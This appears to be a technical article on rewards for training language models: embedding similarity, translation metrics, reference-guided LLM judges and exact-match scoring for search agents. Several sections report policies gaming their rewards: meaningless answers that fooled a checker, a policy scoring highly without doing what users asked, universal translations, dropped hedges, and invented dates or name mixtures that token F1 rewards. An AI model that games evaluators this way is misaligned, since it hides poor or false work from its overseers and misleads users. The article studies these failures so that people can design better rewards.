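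| Format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal below one | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Three digits | 719 | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that models handle long numbers badly partly because they split them into pieces. A model may split "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100", which hides the number's size. Writing the numbers out in words helped only slightly. A version of one model adapted to finance did no better than the original, even though all the questions were about finance.

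This test is harder than a reward's task, because the model must represent that 20 is more than 15 to answer the question. A reward compares the output with a reference that already contains the right number, so it only has to detect a difference. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues, which is closer to the reward's task, put every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared neighboring versions. The similarities were nearly all close to 1, whereas the same numbers without a sentence around them were easier to tell apart. An answer with a date one year off would therefore lose almost no reward.

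SONAR comes with a decoder that turns vectors back into text. Kersting and colleagues added slight random noise to the vectors of two sentences about the cost of a proposed regulation, then decoded the results. The decoder recovered the main estimate of $29 million in all ten attempts, but it got the range of $7.7 to $87 million wrong every time, several times giving $7.7 to $8.7 million. The decoder may have caused some of these errors, but the result suggests that sentences with different numbers can have nearly identical vectors.

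### Present in the vector, lost in the comparison

A high similarity doesn't prove that the vector lacks the negation. Take a simplified sentence vector with two parts, one for the topic and one for whether the claim is affirmed or denied:

$$s = \big(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2},\ \varepsilon\big), \qquad s_{\text{negated}} = \big(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2},\ -\varepsilon\big).$$

Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is

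$$(1-\varepsilon^2) - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon^2.$$

gte-base gave the polar bear negation a similarity of 0.94, which corresponds to $\varepsilon^2 = 0.03$. A program that reads only the second part of the vector could tell the two sentences apart every time, but cosine similarity falls by only 0.06. A paraphrase that changes the rest of the vector more will score lower than the negation.

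*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) examines CLIP, a widely used vision-language model that matches images with text by comparing vectors. When a query names an object, such as "a dog", CLIP scores an image that shows the object above one that doesn't in 88% of comparisons. Changing the query to "no dog" leaves the order of the images almost the same. Images without the object should now score higher, but they do so in only 11.2% of comparisons.

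They then split the query's vector into a part pointing in the object's direction and a remainder. The remainder alone ranked the images correctly 68% of the time, so the vector contained usable information about the negation. Giving the remainder more weight raised the accuracy of the full comparison from 12% to about 66%. Five versions of CLIP with additional training, mostly aimed at negation, scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on the same kind of query. Using CLIP only to estimate whether the object was present, then reversing that estimate outside the model, gave 88.7% accuracy.

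Even for images, the explanation doesn't cover queries of the form "neither A nor B". For these, the remainder pointed the wrong way and ranked images correctly only 17% of the time, so giving it more weight couldn't help. Embedding rewards compare text with text, usually using a single model, so the image figures don't apply to them directly. The better evidence for text is that a simple change to the comparison improves the results without changing the vectors.

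### Repairs

Cao makes that change by giving each position in the vector its own weight. With all vectors scaled to length 1, let $t$ be the vector of a sentence, $p$ that of a paraphrase and $n$ that of the negation. Position $k$ helps to distinguish the paraphrase from the negation by

$$v_k = t_k p_k - t_k n_k.$$

Averaging $v_k$ over many examples and dividing by the largest average gives $\bar v_k$, and the weight is

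$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar v_i}}.$$

A larger $a$ concentrates the weight on the positions that respond to negation. The method needs only a few hundred examples and does not change the embedding model.

Truong and colleagues retrained the embedding model instead. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each sentence in four negated versions and two hedged ones, such as "will probably go", and kept the results for 31,000 sentences. The contrastive loss pulled each sentence's embedding toward those of its hedged versions and away from those of its negated versions.

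| Repair | Task | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Paraphrase or simple negation | 77.3% | 81.9% | 50% |
| Same weights | Negations mixed with antonyms | 58.6% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Weights from 200 harder examples | Negations mixed with antonyms | 59.2% | 73.7% | 33% |
| Same method, models built from language models | Negations mixed with antonyms | 65.1% | 77.0% | 33% |
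| Retraining | Search queries with negation | 8.1% | 40.6% | 25% |

The 8.1% is below chance because the search test scores opposite queries together. Each item has two opposite queries and two documents, and a model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. A model that barely responds to the negation puts the same document first both times, so it gets one query wrong and fails the item.

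Retraining also changed individual similarities a good deal. The similarity of "Global warming is a hoax" to "Global warming is real" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while that of "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

Both repairs reduced general quality. Cao's weights lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 86.6 to 85.7. Retraining lowered it from 80.3 to 77.5 on a broader set of tests, and lowered the score for ordinary search from 43.1 to 35.8. The loss in search would matter little to someone who only wants a reward. But neither team used its repaired similarity to train a policy, and training one might expose errors that a fixed test doesn't contain.

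Developers can also leave the embedding as it is and check for contradictions separately. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) does this for models that give short answers to questions about images. It combines the cosine similarity $S_s$ with two other scores:

$$S = \alpha S_s + (1-\alpha)\big[\beta S_f + (1-\beta) S_e\big].$$

Here $S_f$ comes from a model that checks whether the output and the reference support or contradict each other, and $S_e$ is an F1 score over the names and other entities in the two texts. Suppose both weights are ½ and a contradiction makes $S_f$ zero. With gte-base's similarities from the polar bear example, and the maximum score on everything else, the negation gets 0.72 and the paraphrase 0.91.

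This depends on the contradiction check being reliable. In the medical test where GTE-large reached 23.4%, a RoBERTa model trained to detect support and contradiction reached only 27.0%. It could process just 512 tokens at once, so the researchers had to cut long answers into pieces. The check is therefore a safer choice for short answers than for long ones.

### When every on-topic answer scores high

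Raw cosine similarity is also a poor scale. People rated some of the sentence pairs in Cao's data between 0 and 0.2, which means the sentences had little in common beyond a topic, if that. The E5 models gave these pairs similarities between 0.6 and 1. If nearly every answer on the right subject scores between 0.8 and 0.9, a difference of 0.01 may reflect wording as much as content.

The narrow range matters when a developer adds the similarity to other rewards. If a correct final answer earns 1 point and similarities vary by only 0.03, the similarity has almost no influence in any group that contains both right and wrong answers. When similarity is the only reward, the narrow range doesn't weaken GRPO's signal, because the advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

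Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, met this problem when they trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical school entrance exam. They subtracted a baseline and multiplied the result by 4:

$$R = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{output}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{output}}, v_{\text{average}})\big].$$

The vector $v_{\text{average}}$ is the average embedding of a random set of texts from their data. The factor of 4 spread the reward over most of the range from 0 to 1, which put it on the same scale as their separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and written reasoning.

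The baseline does more than shift the scale, because it differs from one output to another. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the expression in brackets equals

$$v_{\text{output}} \cdot (v_{\text{reference}} - v_{\text{average}}),$$

so the output earns reward for what distinguishes this reference from a typical explanation. A vague answer made of textbook phrases is close to every explanation and loses much of its credit. The table shows this with invented similarities for three outputs.

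| Output | Cosine with reference | Advantage | Cosine with average | Reward after subtraction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | 0.84 | −0.27 | 0.66 | 0.72 | +0.82 |
| The same, with its conclusion negated | 0.83 | −1.07 | 0.66 | 0.68 | +0.59 |
| Vague | 0.86 | +1.34 | 0.78 | 0.32 | −1.41 |

Subtracting the baseline moves the vague answer from first place to last. It doesn't help with negation, because the correct answer and its opposite are equally close to the average. In this example, it even changes the false answer's advantage from negative to positive.

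The other correction sets a threshold τ and rescales whatever lies above it. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), which uses similarity rewards to teach models languages with little training text, defines it as

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

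where *s* is the cosine similarity. The threshold corresponds to the minimum adequate similarity that the policy reaches after an initial round of fine-tuning. Two poor outputs with similarities of 0.55 and 0.60 then both get zero, so training no longer favors one over the other for what may be noise.

The rescaling is linear above the threshold, so if every output in a group clears it, the advantages are exactly those of raw cosine. With τ at 0.8, the three outputs in the table would get 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, and the vague answer would still score highest. If no output clears the threshold, the policy learns nothing from the group. The right threshold also depends on the texts. In two of Kersting and colleagues' tests with the same embedding model, the cutoff between supported and unsupported text corresponded to a similarity of 0.80 for US regulations, while the cutoff between familiar and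 new text was 0.58 for literature.

Some developers reshape the reward in other ways. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* turns its combined score into pass or fail, with a pass mark that starts low and rises during training. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) sets negative similarities to zero and raises the rest to a power. With a power of 8, similarities of 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.66 and 0.27, which makes the best outputs stand out more but can't change their order.

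Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated responses can still earn a high reward. In one training task, the model had to rewrite a positive sentence as a negative one. The reward rose quickly to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of the model's outputs fell almost to zero. A template would produce this pattern, although the reward curve alone can't show whether the rewrites were good.

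### COMET and BLEURT

Unlike cosine similarity, a learned metric can pick up from human ratings which differences matter. COMET, a translation metric from 2020, turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors *s*, *h* and *r*. It then gives a small neural network the combined list

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,],$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. The network could in principle attach a heavy penalty to the small differences that a wrong number causes, much as Cao's weights do for negation. It can only learn this if the rated translations contain enough wrong numbers. BLEURT, from the same year, reads the output and the reference together, so it can compare individual words before it produces a score.

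Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET in 2022 by using it to choose translations between English and German, in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. In this method, a system samples many translations of a sentence and treats each one in turn as a reference for the others. It then picks the translation with the highest average score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{COMET}(\text{source},\, y_i,\, y_j).$$

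The selected translations showed that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names.

The method exposes this weakness because it relies on the metric to reject the errors that random sampling produces. Suppose one sample in ten has the wrong year, which lowers its score by 0.01, while differences in phrasing change scores by 0.05. The choice then depends mostly on phrasing, so the chosen sample has the wrong year almost one time in ten. Amrhein and Sennrich also trained COMET on additional artificial examples of such errors, but this didn't fully remove the problem.

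Training a policy against a metric can turn up texts that selection would rarely find. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan, Wang and colleagues trained translation models against BLEURT using minimum risk training, which samples several translations and shifts probability toward those with better scores, much as GRPO does. The training produced "universal" translations, which score well whatever the source text. BARTScore, another neural metric, had the same defect. Yan, Wang and colleagues attributed it partly to biases in the metrics' training data and partly to the metrics' design.

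Reinforcement learning is particularly likely to reinforce a universal translation. Suppose one sentence scores 0.65 against every reference, while the policy's real translations average 0.60. The sentence gets a positive advantage in most groups where it appears, so its probability rises across many prompts, whereas a correct translation of one source sentence helps with few others. Once every sample in a group is this sentence, the policy gets no signal to move away from it. The average reward has meanwhile risen from 0.60 to 0.65, so the policy appears to be translating better.

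Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding token-level constraints, which also improved the translation systems they trained. A baseline like the one in Pappone and colleagues' reward could help too. A developer could also score each output against references for other prompts and subtract the average of those scores. A universal translation would then earn about zero, but the metric would have to run several more times for each output.

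### Whether newer metrics fix this

Karpinska and colleagues' *DEMETR*, a challenge set that makes one controlled change to each translation, found that learned metrics detected errors substantially better than overlap measures did. However, the learned metrics differed in which errors they were less sensitive to. BERTScore responded strongly to words left untranslated but only weakly to changes of gender. COMET responded much more to a repeated word than to a change in verb aspect, such as between "wrote" and "was writing".

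*ACES*, in which many of the wrong translations stay close to the reference, recommends that developers combine metrics with different strengths and make scores depend more on the source sentence and less on wording shared with the reference. No metric was clearly best in the 2023 round. Some of the previous year's metrics had improved in their new versions and others had got worse, and the recommendations stayed much the same.

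Google's *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) addresses some known failures with artificial training examples, including fluent translations unrelated to the source and translations that omit part of it. The unrelated translations resemble the universal ones that Yan and colleagues found. Training on the artificial examples made the metric better at recognizing these failures, but the results for COMET suggest that such examples may reduce a metric's insensitivity to numbers without removing it.

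The largest follow-up to *ACES* is *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2024), which covers 50 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. Most made little use of the source sentence and still tended to favor translations that share wording with the reference. Different types of metric failed on different errors. The study also extended *ACES* by marking the wrong words in each translation, and metrics designed to locate errors did poorly on this version. Large language models prompted to grade the translations were also unreliable on the challenge set.

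## Judges that read the reference

A reference-guided judge is a language model that grades an output after reading both the output and the reference. The training program puts the prompt, the reference, the output and some grading instructions into a single text and asks the model for a verdict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this as

$$v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c),$$

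where *q* is the question, *r* the reference, *c* the candidate answer and *v* the verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The program then turns the verdict into a reward of 1 or 0.

A judge processes the reference and the output together, whereas an embedding model compresses each into a vector before a fixed formula compares the two. At each layer, the judge updates the vector of each output token using the tokens before it, including those of the reference. It can therefore compare "did show" in the output directly with "did not show" in the reference. Its verdict is a prediction of the next word after all this text. To predict ordinary text well, the model had to learn that "not" reverses a claim and that "older than 65" means the same as "over 65".

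The table uses the clinical trial example again, where the reference was "The trial did not show a benefit for patients over 65". We assume the judge gets all four outputs right.

| Output | Advantage under token F1 | Verdict | Advantage under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial did show a benefit for patients over 65. | +0.95 | 0 | −1 |
| The trial did not show a benefit for patients over 45. | +0.81 | 0 | −1 |
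| The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65. | −0.22 | 1 | +1 |
| Researchers found no advantage in patients older than 65. | −1.55 | 1 | +1 |

A judge's mistakes also get full weight. If the judge misses the wrong age, the sentence with the wrong age gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as the two faithful sentences.

Some judges return a score on a scale instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used scores from 0 to 9, though its judges saw no reference. It averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which separates outputs that would otherwise tie. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 returns 7.4.

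### Checking a short answer

When the answer is short, the judge only has to decide whether it is equivalent to a known one. Wan and colleagues, who needed an inexpensive judge to train search agents, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs five times as much. The two gave the same verdict on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, or 97.62%. The researchers then examined the 28 disagreements by hand:

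| Judge in error | Error | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Accepted a wrong answer | 4 |
| Cheap | Rejected a correct answer | 11 |
| Stronger | Rejected a correct answer | 13 |

The cheaper judge made 15 errors and the stronger, more expensive one made 13, so paying more barely improved accuracy. Of the 28 errors, 24 were false negatives.

High agreement can hide errors that both judges make. Gehrmann asked several language models whether news articles supported summaries of them. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. But every judge matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time, so those two must have given the same wrong verdict on more than a fifth of the summaries. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a smaller model trained for this task correlated better with them (0.59)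 than the best judge did (0.50).

Comparing two short answers is easier than checking a summary against an article, and there is more direct evidence that judges do it well. Wan and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, although a judge that errs 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 verdicts right. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human reviewers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

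Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested many judges on 2,000 answers to reasoning questions. At least two people had labeled each answer, and exactly half of the answers were correct. Because of this balance, a judge's accuracy is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are again the shares of wrong answers accepted and correct ones rejected. The factor from the section on paraphrase that decides whether a policy improves is therefore

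$$1 - a - b = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

The table gives it as "signal".

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Signal | Accuracy without | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 0.92 | 78.9% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 62.1% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 55.4% | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | −0.12 | 44.5% | −0.11 |

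A judge without the reference has to solve the problem itself. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with the reference than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model did without it (80.2%). The smallest Llama model couldn't use the reference at all, and its negative signal means that a policy trained on its verdicts should get worse. *VerifyBench* also reports training runs in mathematics that fit this pattern, in which more accurate judges produced larger gains and weak ones could make the policy worse.

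Judges can still make the same errors as rule-based checkers, though less often, when an answer differs from the reference only in form. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly overall, but only 87.1% of those that listed several values. Judges often rejected a list because its order differed from the reference's, even where order didn't matter. GPT-4o judged 78.1% of equations correctly, and a common mistake was to reject an equation that would match the reference once simplified.

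A harder version of the test contains 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Since 709 of these answers are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and the best judges scored 87.9%. The high accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on difficult ones, which a policy may produce more often as it takes on harder questions.

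### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge's own knowledge can outweigh the reference. Lee and colleagues took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong answer. They then had judges grade one response that agreed with the new reference and one that agreed with the old. The judges were told to grade by the reference provided, so they should have passed the first response and failed the second.

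On science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of responses correctly with the original references, but only 49.8% when the references were replaced with random answers of the same type. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on responses that matched the replacement. With plausible replacements, its accuracy was 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements.

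The loss of accuracy seems to come from the judge's own beliefs rather than from trouble following instructions. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step first increased the loss to 66.2. In contrast, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 85.2% in the version trained to reason and 49.3% in the other version.

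The random replacements are often absurd, so these figures greatly overstate how often a judge would overrule a real reference. Overruling can help when the reference is wrong and the judge is right. It does harm when the reference corrects a common error that the judge shares, because the policy then loses reward for the right answer. This risk seems lower for references that record recent changes, since judges followed the replacement more readily on fast-changing facts, probably because they had weaker beliefs about them.

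### Grading a long answer

Good long answers to the same question can differ, so a judge has to decide how good each one is and can use the reference only as an example of a good answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested how much such an example helps. They gave 11 open models pairs of outputs from five datasets and counted how often each model chose the output that people had preferred. Each model judged every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favor one position. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references for most of the datasets.

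The researchers compared three main sets of instructions for the judge. Under the first, the judge saw no reference and had to pick the output that better followed the prompt. Under the second, it had to pick the output more similar to the reference. Under the third, it had to assess how well the outputs followed the prompt and use the reference to check their facts.

| Dataset | No reference | Pick the more similar | Check instructions and facts |
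|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| MTBench (conversation) | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| HREF (varied instructions) | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

In a GRPO group of two outputs, the better one gets an advantage of +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average advantage would therefore be 0.47 without a reference, 0.55 when the judge looks for similarity to the reference, and 0.58 with the fuller instructions. Even the best of these judges would train the policy toward the worse output in about one pair in five.

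Asking only for similarity achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement. The remaining gap of 1.4 points is statistically significant and has the same sign on all five datasets. So similarity to a good reference was nearly as useful a criterion as a checklist. This is the best evidence for similarity as a standard for long answers, but three features of the experiment limit it.

The two sets of instructions overlap, because the fuller set also tells the judge to consider how closely an output matches the reference and to mark down content that goes beyond it. The comparison is therefore between similarity alone and similarity plus other criteria, so it can't show how a judge would do if it used the reference only to check facts.

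A language model judge also measures similarity differently from BLEU, which counts shared words. The judge can rate a paraphrase as closer to the reference than a near-copy with the conclusion reversed. The 77.7% figure supports similarity as judged by a language model, but it isn't evidence for or against counting shared words.

The references came from a stronger model than the judges, so they were usually a good standard to match. But a judge that scores only similarity can't reward an output for being better than the reference. The experiment doesn't isolate outputs that are better than their references, but these would become more common as a policy approached the quality of the model that wrote the references.

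In one comparison, the instructions mattered more than the reference itself. With an older prompt that included a reference but little guidance on how to use it, judges averaged 74.0% with GPT-4o's references and 73.3% with references they had written themselves. Weak judges gained the most from Shi and colleagues' fuller instructions. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B got slightly worse.

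Recent, much stronger judges can still benefit from reading the reference when the task demands specialist knowledge. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments.

| Judge | All tasks, no reference | All tasks, with reference | Writing, no reference | Writing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
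| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The reference helped most on tasks with a definite answer. On predicting sentences and other decisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On writing tasks, two of the five judges did worse with the reference, perhaps because a legal document can be good without resembling the example. But these losses amount to only about four to seven of the 124 writing pairs. The overall gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the annotators had used the reference answers to write the grading criteria that determined the "correct" choices.

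### Length, formatting and confidence

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with correctness. Lee and colleagues list earlier findings that judges favor outputs that are longer, are well formatted, or don't express uncertainty. The last preference is a particular concern in training because a policy could raise its reward by dropping "probably" from uncertain claims.

The adversarial part of LLMBar consists of pairs chosen so that the worse output has a superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. With a basic prompt and no reference, Shi and colleagues' judges were right on 83.1% of the natural pairs but only 61.7% of the adversarial ones. With another prompt that also lacked a reference, they were right on 54.0% of the adversarial pairs, barely better than guessing. Adding a reference raised accuracy by 7.1 points on the adversarial pairs and 3.4 on the natural ones,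 so it does help judges avoid being misled by superficial appeal.

Reward models have a similar weakness. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether they detect subtle differences in content and whether style skews their scores. *VerifyBench* lists four general-purpose reward models that scored between 88.5% and 93.3% on an older benchmark, RewardBench, but only 71.3% to 72.4% on RM-Bench. These overall scores don't separate the effect of style from that of subtle errors, but they show that a reward model can score high on an ordinary benchmark and still have both weaknesses.

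A benchmark can also reward a bias by accident. In *LegalRewardBench*, the preferred answers are about a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks. A judge that favors longer answers would therefore be more accurate on this benchmark, and any policy trained with that judge would learn the same bias.

Giving the judge a reference changes which style earns reward, but style still affects the verdict. Shi and colleagues' similarity prompt tells the judge to look for a match in both meaning and style. A policy trained this way can earn reward by copying the reference's length and tone, as it could under an overlap reward, although the judge is more likely than an overlap metric to detect wrong content.

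### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

The tests so far use fixed sets of outputs, which don't show how a judge holds up as a training reward.

In their mathematics runs, Huang and colleagues successfully used an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, which lengthened training by 25.7%. They then fine-tuned the model to check answers more accurately. On a fixed test, the fine-tuned model recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

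As a reward, the fine-tuned checker was worse. After about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same outputs fell, because the policy had found meaningless answers that the checker accepted. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6, barely higher than with the rules alone.

Huang and colleagues then gave many checkers worthless answers designed to fool them. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of one type of manipulation from 21.7% to 35.0%. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model was also vulnerable, though no policy had exploited it, so training with it may have gone well only because the policy didn't find the weakness. Larger models were usually harder to fool.

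xVerify, a checker with 3 billion parameters, resisted nearly all these attempts. It outputs only a verdict, with no written reasoning that an answer could influence. When the researchers used it as a training reward, its verdicts stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

Liu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about reasoning, in a setting without references. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its scores, used those judges to train policies on general instructions, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed outputs (100 is perfect agreement), and how gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with each judge.

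| Judge used as reward | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's rating of the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed outputs didn't predict how well it would work in training. The judge in the second row agreed best, yet the policies trained with it learned to score well with it while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell. Making the non-reasoning judges larger only delayed this, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it.

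The high ratings in the last two rows were misleading too. The researchers read the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned a systematic way to get high scores without doing what users asked. The method also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote that model's instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative writing benchmark.

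So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Reasoning made Liu and colleagues' judges harder to exploit in ways that gpt-oss-120b would detect, but the policy eventually found a weakness that the judge and gpt-oss-120b shared. The result also casts some doubt on the usual safeguard of checking a training judge against a stronger one, as Huang and colleagues did. That check detects exploitation only if the stronger judge doesn't overrate the same outputs.

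Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run theirs as to train the policy. Judges that compare outputs in pairs need even more compute, because a group of *n* outputs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for a group of eight. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with one that scored each output separately.

A reference might have helped Liu and colleagues' judges by showing them what a real attempt at the task looks like. But it might not have been enough, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker had the correct answer in its prompt and still accepted unrelated answers.

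## Short answers: agents trained on exact match, token F1 or a judge

A search agent often has to answer before it has found everything the question asks for. It may have found the month of a birth but not the day, or two candidates for a name. The reward determines which answer scores highest on average, and training moves the agent toward that answer.

### What pays when the agent is unsure

Under token F1, as under ROUGE-L, adding a word raises the expected reward if the word's chance of matching is more than half the current expected score. *EviRover* (2026), which trains a vision agent to mark regions of an image with boxes, derives a similar condition. An extra box raises the agent's reward only if the new match is good enough relative to the score of the boxes already drawn.

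Suppose a question asks for a birth date, and the reference gives the day, month and year, such as "17 June 1943". The agent knows the month and year, but all 30 days are equally likely. The table gives the average reward for three answers. The judge in the last column accepts only the complete, correct date.

| Answer | Token F1 | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1943 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
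| A guessed day, June 1943 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| I don't know the day, June 1943 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

"June 1943" matches two of the three reference words and scores 4/5. Adding a day raises the expected score only if the day is right more than 40% of the time, and a guess is right only 3% of the time. The sentence in which the agent says the day is unknown has seven words, two of which match, so it scores 4/10. Token F1 therefore favors leaving the day out, but it halves the reward if the agent explains why. Under exact match and this judge, only the guess can earn any reward.

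GRPO pushes the agent in the same direction, though the agent doesn't do this calculation. Suppose four of eight outputs say "June 1943" and the other four guess a day, all wrongly. Token F1 gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the guesses −1. Exact match gives all eight a reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing. But in about 13% of such groups, at least one guess is right. If exactly one is, exact match gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven outputs −0.38. The guesses then average +0.38 and the short answers −0.38. Over many questions, exact match slowly teaches the agent to guess a day rather than leave it out.

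Token F1 discourages guessing in this example only because the agent already knows most of the answer. Suppose instead that it has narrowed the year to five possibilities and doesn't know the month or day. Naming one of the years scores 0.10 on average, and adding another word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 5% chance of matching. A random month has an 8% chance, so adding one raises the expected score to 0.11. To maximize its score, this agent should make up a month, even though an agent that knows the month and year should leave out a day it is 39% sure of. Someone who reads "June 1943" can see that the day is missing but can't tell that the month was a guess.

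### Lists and mixtures

Token F1 also pays for naming several candidates. If *k* one-word names are equally likely, a single guess earns 1/*k* on average. A list of all *k* always contains the right one, so it earns

$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

With two names, the list scores 0.67 and the guess 0.50. With ten, the scores are 0.18 and 0.10. For large *k*, the list scores almost twice as high as the guess. When the names aren't equally likely, adding a second name raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely as the first.

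These figures assume a bare list. "Oslo Bergen" earns 0.67, "Oslo or Bergen" earns 0.50, and "either Oslo or Bergen" earns 0.40, less than a single guess. Token F1 therefore favors listing two cities without indicating that they are alternatives.

Because token F1 gives credit for each matching word, the highest-scoring answer can even be one that the agent gives no chance of being correct. Suppose the agent assigns a 40% probability to the reference being "Anna Weber", 30% to "Clara Schmidt" and 30% to "Clara Vogel". "Anna Weber" earns 0.40 on average. "Clara Weber" is not a candidate but earns 0.50, because "Clara" matches 60% of the time and "Weber" 40%. Listing all five words earns 0.57. Under exact match, "Clara Weber" earns nothing and the best answer is the likeliest name, "Anna Weber".

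A judge's score for such answers depends on its instructions. OpenAI's sample grading prompt gives half credit to an answer that is "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference. If the judge gives half credit both to "June 1943" and to the right month with the wrong day, guessing the day still earns slightly more on average (0.52) than omitting it (0.50). But such a judge could also give 0.50 to the sentence that admits not knowing the day, because it doesn't penalize the extra words as token F1 does.

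### An "exact match" that may not have been exact

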